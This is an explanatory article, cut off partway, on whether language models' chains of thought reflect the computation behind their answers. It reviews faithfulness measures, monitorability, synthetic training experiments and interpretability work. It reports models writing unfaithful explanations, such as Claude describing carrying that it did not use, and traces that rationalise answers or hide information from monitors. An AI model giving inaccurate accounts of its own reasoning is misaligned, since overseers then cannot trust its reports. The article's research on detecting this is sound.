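# Do Chains of Thought Reflect the Rules That Produce a Language Model's Answers?

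## What a chain of thought is and what it would mean for it to show the governing rule

A chain of thought, also called a reasoning trace or simply a trace, is the text of intermediate steps that a large language model writes before its final answer. People disagree about whether a trace records how the model reached its answer, partly because they use the same words to ask different questions. It is natural to read a trace as such a record because models that write one often answer better than models that must reply at once, and the steps tend to read like a competent person's working.

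The term "chain of thought" comes from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Without any extra training, they gave a model a handful of worked examples, with the steps written out, followed by a new question, and let it continue in the same style. The method helped only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets); smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than without them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled. Models that wrote a row of dots in place of the steps did about as well as models that answered directly, and so did models that gave their reasoning after the answer, so writing the steps in words before the answer evidently helped. Wei and colleagues described the chain as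 "an interpretable window", but added that nobody had fully characterised the computation behind an answer.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had built GSM8K from 8,500 problems, with solutions in ordinary language by the people who wrote the problems. They too found that steps mattered: a model of 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote a full solution first and 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer directly. One problem, which Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, reprint as their model case, concerns a candle that loses 2 centimetres for every hour it burns. How much shorter is it after burning from one o'clock to five? The solution, stripped of its wording, has two lines:

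> 5 − 1 = 4 hours
>
> 2 × 4 = 8 centimetres

A person wrote this one, but models learn to produce text of just this form.

### How a transformer writes a trace

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words, numbers or fragments of them). The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier positions in the text into the vector at the current position, and another operation then transforms each vector separately. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. After the final layer, the network converts the last position's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Each run through the layers, called a forward pass, produces one token, which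 the software appends to the text as input for the next pass.

After the model has written "2 × 4 =", one forward pass produces the 8. Attention gives that pass access to the 4 in the trace, and also to the 2, the one o'clock and the five o'clock in the question, along with the stored results of the network's earlier computations at those positions. The architecture doesn't require the model to use the written 4 to produce the 8.

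Inside the network, information moves only upwards through the layers and forwards along the text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the trace is therefore the only route by which a result from a late layer can re-enter an early one. Any computation with more successive steps than the layers can hold has to go through the text at some point. This is a good reason to think that models use their traces to work out answers to hard problems. It's a weaker reason in the candle's case, since two small sums may well fit into one pass. It also doesn't guarantee that the tokens have their ordinary meanings, though Korbak and colleagues expect that they mostly do, because models first learn from human text.

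Because the trace is ordinary input, a researcher can stop a model, change a word in the trace and restart it. The network then processes the altered word just as it would have processed its own. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) gives this as the reason trace-editing experiments are possible.

Some recent models, called "looped" transformers, run the same layers more than once for each token. Raschka, in a September 2026 article, describes a small one that sends every token through its 22 layers twice. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does something similar. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of computation in its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Looping lets a model do more computation per token without writing it down, but the amount is still limited, and the model still writes its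 trace one token at a time.

### What training rewards

In the older and more basic kind of training, the network learns to predict the next token of existing text. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that follows. If "8" follows "2 × 4 =" and the network gave it a probability of 0.6, the penalty is about 0.51; at 0.99 it is about 0.01. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the total over all tokens, so the 4 in the middle of the solution counts as much as the 8 at the end. The penalty depends only on the network's predictions, so a network that gets the 8 from the written "2 × 4" and one that gets it straight from the question can score equally well. Wang and colleagues make this point about a simplified version of the task, and they test which of the two procedures training favours.

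Reinforcement learning works from the model's own output. The clearest published case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets out the recipe. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct, plus a formatting reward for putting the reasoning between markers. Nothing constrained what the reasoning contained. For each question the procedure sampled 16 outputs and scored each one against its group:

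A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs are right, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The right outputs then score about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in high-scoring outputs more probable and those in low-scoring outputs less probable. Because the score applies to the whole output, an unused or mistaken step in a right solution is reinforced as much as the step that produced the answer.

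The method raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the successor model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for keeping to one language and accepted slightly worse performance. Korbak and colleagues compare a trace to a hidden state when training rewards only the answer, because such training shapes the trace only through its contribution to that answer. This removes one source of distortion, since the reasoning isn't rewarded for looking good, but it doesn't push the trace to be accurate either.

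### Rules that fit and rules that guide

Suppose a model writes out the candle solution correctly. This raises three questions. The first is whether the model has learned the rule shown in the steps: subtract the starting time from the finishing time, then multiply by the rate. If it has, it should handle other times, other rates and problems that are not about candles. The second is whether that rule produced this particular 8. The problem has been public since 2021, so a model that has learned to subtract and multiply might still have retrieved the 8 from memory. The third is how the network did it, that is, which hidden states carried the 4 and what turned it into an 8. An experimenter may establish that the answer depends on the written 4 without knowing how the network multiplies. People often cite evidence on one of these questions as though it settled another. A high benchmark score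 is evidence about what a model has learned, but much weaker evidence about where any single answer came from.

The distinction between conforming to a rule and following it predates language models. *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, by the philosopher W. V. Quine (1970), describes two imaginary systems of English grammar that pick out exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from one system, boys at another school learn it from the other, and they all end up sounding alike. Both systems fit every boy's speech, meaning that they describe it truly, but each system guides only the half of the boys who learned from it. Quine calls guiding "a matter of cause and effect".

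For Quine, a rule guides only someone who knows it and can state it. He was arguing against Noam Chomsky, who held that native speakers follow one definite grammar without being able to put it into words. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what evidence could favour one unconscious grammar over another that yields the same sentences. His answer was that the difference would have to show up in some further disposition to behave. The usual view is that Chomsky met this challenge, but King argues in *Quine and Chomsky* that he did not.

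A language model may state a rule in its chain of thought without following it, the reverse of a native speaker who follows a rule but cannot state it. Such a rule meets Quine's requirement that it be statable but not his requirement that it cause the behaviour. His demand for a further disposition still applies, and an experimenter can meet it by replacing the written "4 hours" with "3 hours" and letting the model finish. An answer of 6 means that the model used the written step, which Wang and colleagues call stepwise reasoning. An answer of 8 suggests that the model skipped the step and worked from the question, though it may instead have detected the error and corrected it. The governing rule is the procedure that determines the answer, and reading the output on the unaltered problem cannot identify it because both procedures fit that output.

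### Faithful, valid, legible, monitorable

Four words describe what a trace may be good for, and the candle can separate them.

A trace is faithful when it reflects the computation that produced the answer. It is valid when its steps correctly derive the answer, whether or not the model relied on them. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, insist on distinguishing the two. If the model retrieved its 8 from memory and wrote the two correct lines around it, the trace is valid but unfaithful. The trace is faithful but invalid if the model wrote "5 + 1 = 6 hours" and used that 6 to get its answer of 12. Wei and colleagues checked for validity when they read 50 of one model's traces with correct answers and found sound reasoning in 48. The result was encouraging, but reading the traces could not show whether that reasoning had produced the answers.

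*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) grades legibility from 0 to 4 by whether the user could follow the text unaided. A confused or mistaken trace can still get full marks, as the "5 + 1 = 6" version would. The correct solution in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, would score close to 0 even though it contains every step. The paper uses a separate grade, "coverage", for whether the text contains the steps needed to reach the answer. Five reasoning models scored above 97% on legibility and above 95% on coverage, counting only correct answers to hard problems.

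A trace is monitorable to the extent that an observer can use it to predict something that matters about the model's behaviour. This depends on the observer and on what they want to know. Suppose the candle trace opens with a remark that the folder contains an answer sheet listing 8, then works through arithmetic that the model didn't use to get its answer. The arithmetic is unfaithful, but the remark still alerts anyone checking for cheating. An automated monitor could also understand the encoded solution even if a human monitor couldn't.

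### Competing definitions of faithfulness

Of the four terms, "faithful" is the most problematic. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for faithfulness. The steps must be sound, meaning that they follow the standards of correct reasoning. They must be causally relevant, which rules out any step whose negation would leave the answer unchanged. They must also be complete, disclosing all the factors that mattered. Nwadike and colleagues instead treat soundness as separate from faithfulness. Barez and colleagues also distinguish a faithful trace from a merely causal one, whose steps affect the answer but leave out other influences.

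Wang and colleagues offer two definitions. By the consistency test, a trace is faithful if its step and its answer both match the correct ones. The intervention test requires a correct first step as well, and adds that the final answer must follow the written step even when an experimenter changes it. Applied to single candle traces, the definitions give these verdicts:

| Trace | Nwadike and colleagues | Barez and colleagues | Wang and colleagues, consistency | Wang and colleagues, intervention |
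|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps, but the 8 came from memory | unfaithful | unfaithful | faithful | unfaithful |
| "5 + 1 = 6 hours", and the 6 led to an answer of 12 | faithful | unfaithful | unfaithful | unfaithful |
| "5 + 1 = 6 hours", but the answer is 8 | unfaithful | unfaithful | unfaithful | unfaithful |

The middle row shows why the narrower sense suits a question about governing rules. The model in that row computes its answer by a bad rule, and its chain of thought shows that rule, which is what someone looking for the rule wants to see.

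Completeness is the most contested condition. A common test slips a hint into the question and marks a trace unfaithful if the hint changed the answer but the trace doesn't mention it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a reply to Barez and colleagues, Zaman and Srivastava object that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A network computes many things in parallel, so any sequential account in prose must omit some of them. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. Barez and colleagues also allow some compression and don't require a one-to-one match with the internal computation. The main question is therefore which omissions are harmless. A hint that flips the answer is part of the governing rule, so a reader who doesn't know about it will misjudge what the model would do without it, however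 much the written steps influenced the answer.

*Position* (2026) instead defines a trace as faithful if the model's answers to altered versions of the question match what the trace implies. For example, if the question is changed so that the candle burns until six, the answer should be 10. This is worth checking, but in Quine's terms it still tests fit, just over a wider range of cases, since a model that ignores its written steps and works from the question would also pass.

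These differences show up in the measurements. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work by Parcalabescu and Frank in which measures gave divergent results on the same data. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that existing measures capture different aspects of faithfulness and are not interchangeable. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways for a trace to fail: it may rationalise an answer the network had already settled, support computation that the words do not describe, or hide information in the choice of words. No single test detects all three. According to Emmons and colleagues, this is because nobody can yet read a network's internal computation well enough to compare a trace with it, so every score is a proxy. In hint experiments, a simple text search credits any trace that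 mentions the hint, whether or not the trace says that the hint decided the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) found that such classification choices change the results substantially, and recommends publishing every faithfulness figure with a precise description of how the traces were classified.

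## How training leads a model to follow its written steps or skip them

Commercial language models learn from text that outsiders cannot inspect, so it is hard to say why one of them learned to use or ignore its written steps. Wang and colleagues avoided this difficulty by training small transformers from scratch on a task that keeps only the basic structure of the candle problem. Each example has a question that needs two operations, a written step that carries out the first, and an answer. They could then change the training text and see which procedure the network learned.

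Each training example is a line of 11 tokens and an end marker, in this format:

> a × b − c → d − c → e

The first expression is the question, the second is the written step (d stands for the product of a and b), and e is the answer. The numbers run from 0 to 96. The arithmetic is modulo 97, which means taking the remainder after division by 97, so every result stays in that range. One example runs:

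> 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

In ordinary arithmetic the result would be −1, and adding 97 gives 96.

Wang and colleagues generated 2,000,000 such lines and damaged some of them. With probability ε₁ they replaced numbers in the question with random ones, and with probability ε₂ they did the same to the written step. They left the answer unchanged, so it stayed correct for the original problem. A damaged line might read "2 × 9 − 19 → 50 − 19 → 96", where the written step is wrong but the answer is right.

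The network had three layers, hidden states of 128 numbers, and roughly 600,000 parameters. It learned by predicting the next token, with the penalty applying only from the first arrow onwards, so it learned to write the step and the answer but not the question.

### Telling the two procedures apart

Wang and colleagues' two definitions of faithfulness, by consistency and by intervention, each come with their own measures. One measure of consistency is the reasoning inconsistency ratio (RIR), which looks for right answers that come after wrong steps:

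> RIR₁ = (traces with a wrong step and a right answer) / (traces with a wrong step)

A second version, RIR₂, divides the same count by the number of traces with a right answer. A high value suggests that the model did not get those answers from its written steps.

The intervention measure relies on the same kind of edit as the one to the candle's "4 hours". If an experimenter replaces the 18 in the example with 50, a stepwise model works out 50 − 19 and answers 31, while a skip-step model still answers 96. The interventional non-flip rate (INR) is the share of n test questions on which the model's most probable answer survives such a change:

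> INR = (1/n) × Σ 1[top answer given q and s = top answer given q and s*]

Here q is the question, s is the step the model wrote and s* is the altered step. The bracket is 1 if the two answers are the same and 0 if they differ. An INR of 0 means every change to the step changed the answer, and an INR of 1 means none did.

A low INR shows that the step affects the answer, but not that the network correctly derives the answer from it. A network that reacted to every altered step by guessing at random would also score close to 0. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared the network's full set of probabilities with three reference patterns: perfect stepwise reasoning, perfect skip-step reasoning, and equal probability for every number. They measured the distance to each with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

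### Why clean data favour the written step

When both noise levels are zero, either procedure predicts every answer perfectly, so both get the same training penalty and test score. Yiqiao Zhong, one of the three authors, notes this in a blog post, *emergent reasoning* (2026). The networks trained on clean lines still became stepwise, with an INR of 0.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-based training to produce the simplest function that fits the data. Computing the answer from the step takes one operation on two numbers, while computing it from the question takes two operations on three. There are also far fewer possible subtractions (97², or 9,409) than possible questions (97³, or 912,673), so two million training lines contain each subtraction more than 200 times on average and each question about twice.

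To check that simplicity mattered and not position, the researchers reversed the order, putting the simple expression first as the question and the complicated one second as the "step". The network still computed its answer from the simple expression. Altering that expression shifted the network's predictions by an average KL divergence of 24.7 in the original order and 26.0 in the reversed one. In the reversed order, however, relying on the simple expression meant ignoring the written step, and RIR₁ went from 0 to 1.

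They also made the question harder by replacing a × b − c with (a + b) × c − d and using a modulus of 29, so that a network that skips the step has to do three operations at once. With ε₁ fixed at 0.01, networks given the harder question kept using the step at higher levels of noise. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Google's much larger Gemma models, whose answers follow edited steps more often on harder tasks.

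Enough noise in the step can overcome the preference for stepwise reasoning. Wang and colleagues trained networks at question noise levels from 0.01 to 0.5 and step noise levels from 0 to 0.7. For each level of question noise, unfaithfulness stayed low up to a critical level of step noise and then rose sharply. This critical level was higher when the question was noisier, because skipping the step then helped less. Zhong's post reports that stepwise reasoning persisted even when the step was slightly noisier than the question, so simplicity evidently outweighs a small advantage in accuracy.

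### Four phases of training

A single network can use several procedures in turn during training. Wang and colleagues followed one network for 62,500 updates, with ε₁ at 0.01 and ε₂ at 0.1, and divided its training into four phases, numbered 0 to 3.

In phase 0, which lasted about 1,000 updates, the network learned the format, including where to put operators and arrows. In phase 1 it reasoned stepwise and got about 90% of answers right, the maximum possible when relying on a step that is wrong 10% of the time. In phase 2, a mixed mode, it gave the shared answer when the question and the step agreed, and spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers when they conflicted. Accuracy stayed at about 90%. In phase 3 the network worked from the question alone, and accuracy rose to about 99%.

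So the most accurate version of the network ignored its written steps, and someone choosing between saved versions by their scores would have picked it. Wang and colleagues warn that long training on worked solutions may reduce faithfulness for this reason.

The two noise levels are enough to show why the network moves on from phase 1. The following calculation is not in the paper. It ignores the rare cases in which damaged numbers happen to give the original result. The question and the step conflict when noise has altered at least one of them:

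> only the step altered: 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099
>
> only the question altered: 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009
>
> both altered: 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

The question and the step therefore conflict in 10.9% of lines. In those lines, the question is intact about 91% of the time (0.099 / 0.109) and the step about 8%, so a network that follows the question will be right far more often than one that follows the step.

The same reasoning gives the average penalty on the answer for each way of answering. The penalty is the negative logarithm described earlier, and each row gives the average for a network that assigns the best probabilities its rule allows.

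| How the network answers | ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.1 | ε₁ = 0.1, ε₂ = 0.01 | ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the step alone | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Shared answer if they agree, all 97 numbers equally likely if not | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| From the question alone | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Best possible weighing of both | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

In the first setting, each successive phase lowers the penalty, from 0.78 to 0.50 to 0.10. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that most of the sharp drops in the training penalty came at the changes of phase. The bottom row shows that the step still helps in this setting, because the answer is nearly certain when the step and the question agree. INR doesn't measure this benefit, since it is based only on the most probable answer. In the second setting, the step is the better guide, and the network settled into stepwise reasoning.

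The result is harder to explain in the third setting, where the question and the step are equally noisy. Each is the intact one in 47% of conflicts, so the best prediction gives nearly half of the probability to each of the two candidate answers and very little to the other 95 numbers. Wang and colleagues report that the network stayed in the mixed mode for the whole run, and they explain in the main text that combining the two expressions gives the smallest loss. The best combination does have the smallest loss, 0.21, but a uniform spread has a loss of 0.87, which is worse than using the step alone. Since the training loss kept falling, the network's predictions were presumably less uniform than the description suggests. Their appendix gives a better explanation, which is that the predictions never reached the optimal distribution and the network may have been stuck at a local minimum or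 saddle point, where small changes to the parameters bring little improvement.

The phases also vary between runs. Across three training sets drawn from the same distribution, the phases occurred at different times, and the final phase sometimes differed. A five-layer network on the same task went through the early phases quickly and was skipping the step by about 10,000 updates, without the temporary rise in uncertainty that marks the mixed mode. The full sequence reappeared when Wang and colleagues raised the modulus to 113, which suggests that the phases depend on how hard the task is for the network.

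### A consistency check inside the network

The network must somehow detect a conflict between the question and the step to become less certain when they conflict. Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this by feeding the network matching and conflicting lines at different points in training. One measure, hidden state contrast, takes the largest value in the final layer's output vector at the answer position and averages the difference between the two kinds of line. A second compares the last layer's attention scores. Both rose sharply as the mixed phase began and fell as the network shifted to skipping the step. They call this implicit self-verification and suggest it is a basis for the checking that large models do in words.

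The results show that the network distinguishes the two kinds of line. But any network that gives them different predictions must also represent them differently inside, and Wang and colleagues did not alter the hidden states to see whether the uncertainty would go away. The network also never corrects anything, so these experiments do not test the much larger step to a model that writes "wait, that's wrong" and repairs its working.

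### Shortcuts

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues changed the format to (a ± b) × c → d × c → e and the modulus to 38, which sometimes let the network get the answer from c alone. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever d is. If c is 19, the answer is 0 for every even d. Wang and colleagues also count c = 2 as a shortcut, though it gives 0 for only 2 of the 38 values of d. They compared questions with these three values of c against a full sample and concluded that the network skips its written step more when a shortcut is available. They liken such shortcuts to cues in a prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours option C.

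They write that INR was lower on the shortcut questions, but they almost certainly meant "higher". By their own definition, a lower INR would mean that the network depended on the step more, yet in the plot's caption they describe INR as becoming large early and treat this as a sign of unfaithfulness. The other measures support the caption, because on shortcut questions right answers followed wrong steps more often and altering the step changed the predictions less.

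A more serious problem with the comparison is that when c is 0, even a perfectly stepwise network will give the same answer after someone changes d, because anything multiplied by 0 is 0. If the three values of c are equally common and the intervention changes d but not c, such a network would keep its answer on about half of the shortcut questions. A stepwise network that wrote a wrong d would also often get the right answer. Some of the apparent skipping may therefore come from the arithmetic, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the noise results.

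### Other networks trained from scratch

Wang and colleagues' networks are tiny, write a single step and learn without reinforcement learning. The noise is random, whereas mistakes in human solutions tend to follow patterns. It is also not entirely clear what the skip-step networks learned. There are more than twice as many training lines as possible questions, so most test questions had probably appeared in training, and a network that ignored the step may have memorised many of the results. Zhong hypothesises in a post that low-noise traces can turn pattern-matching models into causal reasoners, but notes that this is untested beyond the synthetic task.

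In an earlier study, *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) found the phases in the opposite order. They trained 12-layer transformers on invented facts about 1,000 entities and on questions that combine several facts, such as sorting three entities by height. Early in training, the networks often gave right answers after skipping or contradicting the steps, but later their steps and answers agreed. The order probably differs because these training traces contained no deliberate errors. Wang and colleagues' networks also ended up stepwise when trained on clean data. The two studies give different practical advice, however. Pengmei and colleagues recommend longer training to align the trace with the answer, which would be a bad idea if many of the steps were wrong.

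In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case of noise by training models on traces that belong to different problems. The models had 124 million parameters and were trained on synthetic school mathematics. They learned to write an irrelevant solution and then answer the actual question. They solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. A model that wrote no trace scored 25% on fifteen operations, and one trained on correct traces scored 99%. So the models could skip the trace only on problems they could solve without it, as the experiment with the harder question suggested.

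Milder damage to the training traces lowered accuracy much less. When Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the words in the first 30% of each trace's sentences and left the rest intact, the model still solved 75% of the fifteen-operation problems. None of the traces it wrote was valid, but the text evidently still contained something useful. The researchers didn't test which parts of the text the answers depended on.

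Irrelevant traces had a quite different effect in mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 380 million parameters to find a path after writing out the record of a standard search algorithm. A model trained on correct records solved 79.9% of mazes, one trained on records from other mazes solved 83.3%, and one trained without records solved only 10.0%. The irrelevant text must have helped for some reason other than its meaning. In a smaller training set, they also varied the share of records swapped for those of other mazes. Accuracy fell when they swapped a few and recovered as the share approached 100%. This may be because the network can neither rely on the record nor safely disregard it when the two kinds are mixed, which would fit the noise experiments.

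### What reinforcement learning changes

Wang and colleagues left reinforcement learning for future work. Unlike next-token prediction, reinforcement learning doesn't train the model to copy anyone's steps, so there is no fixed level of noise in the data. The reward usually depends only on the answer, so a model that can reach the answer without using its trace loses no reward by doing so.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested what happens in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, separately on 40 puzzle-like tasks. To see how much the trace mattered, they cut it off after every token and measured the probability of the model's eventual answer at that point:

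> CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), for k from 1 to T

CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning. T is the length of the trace, p_k is the probability of the answer after k tokens, p_T is its probability after the whole trace, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of distance between distributions. A CIR near 0 means the model's answer was already set before it wrote anything. A high CIR means the answer became probable only towards the end of the trace.

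CIR fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. Accuracy often still rose. For example, on a task of rotating, mirroring and cropping grids of numbers, the model improved while its traces shrank to vague plans. Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer immediately. This worked about as well as training with a trace on the tasks where the traces had ended up both unimportant and uninformative, but clearly worse on the others. CIR and clarity rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

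Traces that were important before training also tended to remain important afterward. On eight tasks with scores near zero, Yu and colleagues trained the model before reinforcement learning on a few worked solutions by a stronger model, with the final answers removed. Without this step, CIR dropped from about 0.1 to 0.05 during reinforcement learning. With 64 solutions, it reached about 0.4, and accuracy also ended up higher. This fits Zhong's hypothesis about low-noise traces, though the solutions also taught the model a method it may have lacked.

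Adding CIR to the reward also raised CIR, without loss of accuracy. This result is harder to interpret because a model could score well by delaying the decisive step until the end. However, the traces did contain more concrete working, and in a separate test, another model was better able to recover the answer from the trace alone.

Rewarding consistent traces does not always work. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that, in models that take images as well as text, reinforcement learning often lowered the share of responses whose trace was correct and matched the answer. When the researchers rewarded only right answers with a consistent trace and added misleading examples to the training data, the models fell back on shortcuts.

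Valmeekam and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to their maze models, with a reward that did not depend on the records. One model trained on correct records went from solving 79.9% of mazes to 89.6%, and the records behind its right answers stayed about 98% valid. Another went from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its right answers with valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The model trained on swapped records reached 99.5% and never wrote a valid record. The effect on validity depended on what the model had learned before reinforcement learning.

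Reinforcement learning can make traces more informative without making answers depend on them more. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained models of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics, code, science and instruction-following. Monitorability often improved, mostly in the first 300 of 800 updates, and most consistently when training included instruction-following. As monitorability improved, attention to the prompt increased, but attention from the answer to the reasoning often decreased. This evidence is only suggestive, because attention is a rough guide to what a network uses.

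### Larger models on a task with known steps

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, ran a similar altered-step test on 25 existing open models of up to 14 billion parameters. Each model had to track four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps, writing out the full arrangement after each swap. As in the arithmetic task, the correct state is known at every point. Xin replaced one written arrangement with a different one and checked whether the model continued from it.

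The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the altered arrangement 16–18% of the time, and the largest followed it 97–100%. Much of this difference reflects competence, because a model that can't track the boxes can't follow an edit either. But among the more capable models, the trend with size held even when Xin counted only problems on which the model's own steps had been right. Without written steps, the capable models performed at chance on problems with four or more swaps.

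The two-swap problems suggest that larger networks don't skip more of their written steps, even though they can do more in a single pass. The largest post-trained Qwen3 model (post-training is the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) solved 58% of these problems without writing anything. Yet it failed to follow only about 7 of 1,800 edits across all lengths, so it must have followed nearly all of the 300 edits to two-swap problems, including many it could have solved directly. Simplicity bias would predict this, because applying one swap to a written arrangement is easier than applying two to the original. The prompt may also have contributed, because in its three worked examples each arrangement followed from the one before.

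Xin also compared each Qwen3 model before and after post-training. In models with at least 4 billion parameters, the rate of following edits differed by less than 3 percentage points between the two versions, again counting only problems where the model's own steps had been right. On this task, then, these models had already learned to use their written steps from ordinary next-token prediction.

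## What the network computes when it writes a single step

Even a model that relies on its written steps has to use a forward pass to compute each new number, such as the 8 that follows "2 × 4 =" in the candle trace. Most research on how a network computes a single step uses arithmetic, because researchers can compare the network's method with a textbook rule. The textbook rule for adding 36 and 59 is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

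### How one model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model's neurons (the individual numbers that a layer computes on the way to its output) are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that transform every vector separately. The substitute imitates the MLPs' output using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a number that ends in 6. For each prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, whose arrows show how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

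Because the graph describes the substitute, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues tested such hypotheses by suppressing or swapping features in the original model, and they report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For this sum, the graph shows two routes running in parallel:

> rough size: a number near 36 plus a number near 60 → a sum near 92
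>
> last digit: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 → a sum ending in 5

The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The last-digit route resembles the table of one-digit sums that people memorize, but neither route carries a 1. The rough estimate makes carrying unnecessary as long as it falls within 5 of the true sum. If the estimate had been 89, the model would presumably have answered 85.

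When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the textbook rule, including the carried 1. They also traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. The explanation is therefore valid but unfaithful. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, a different process from the one that produced its circuits for adding.

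The model gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer. If the model had written out the carrying first, later passes could have used the written 15 and 1. The example shows that a model can misdescribe what it did in a single pass. It is not evidence that models ignore steps written before the answer.

The same last-digit feature was active in text that contains no explicit sum. It appeared in a table of astronomical measurements, where the next time had to end in 5, and in an academic reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 belongs to 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9", the model predicted 1998 instead. Claude evidently has a general arithmetic mechanism that it can apply wherever addition is needed, not just a memory of one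 sum.

### Heuristics and rotations

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons that do arithmetic in four open models, chiefly Llama3-8B. They used activation patching, which copies part of one run into another. They first ran the model on "21 + 17 =" and saved each component's output. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =", replacing one component's output with the saved version. If this made the correct answer, 158, less likely or the first problem's answer, 38, more likely, that component mattered to the calculation. They repeated the test for every component and position to map which ones mattered.

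A few attention heads (the units that carry out attention within a layer) copied the numbers and the operator to the last position. The MLPs in the second half of the network then produced the answer, and about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to do this. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded, for example, when the first number was even. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest.

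Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the important neurons to patterns like these. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems with that pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, so other patterns partly made up for the loss. The problems the model failed had slightly more relevant neurons than the ones it solved, but those neurons added less to the right answer's score. The researchers conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or memorised answers. They also examined published versions of Pythia-6.9B saved throughout its training. The heuristics built up gradually and already accounted for most of the model's accuracy in the earliest version that was good at arithmetic.

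Small networks can learn a much tidier computation. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, the same kind of arithmetic that Wang and colleagues later used. The training set held 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This delayed improvement is known as grokking.

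The network had learned to add by rotation. It places each number on five circles, adds the angles, and gives each possible answer c a score close to this:

> score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

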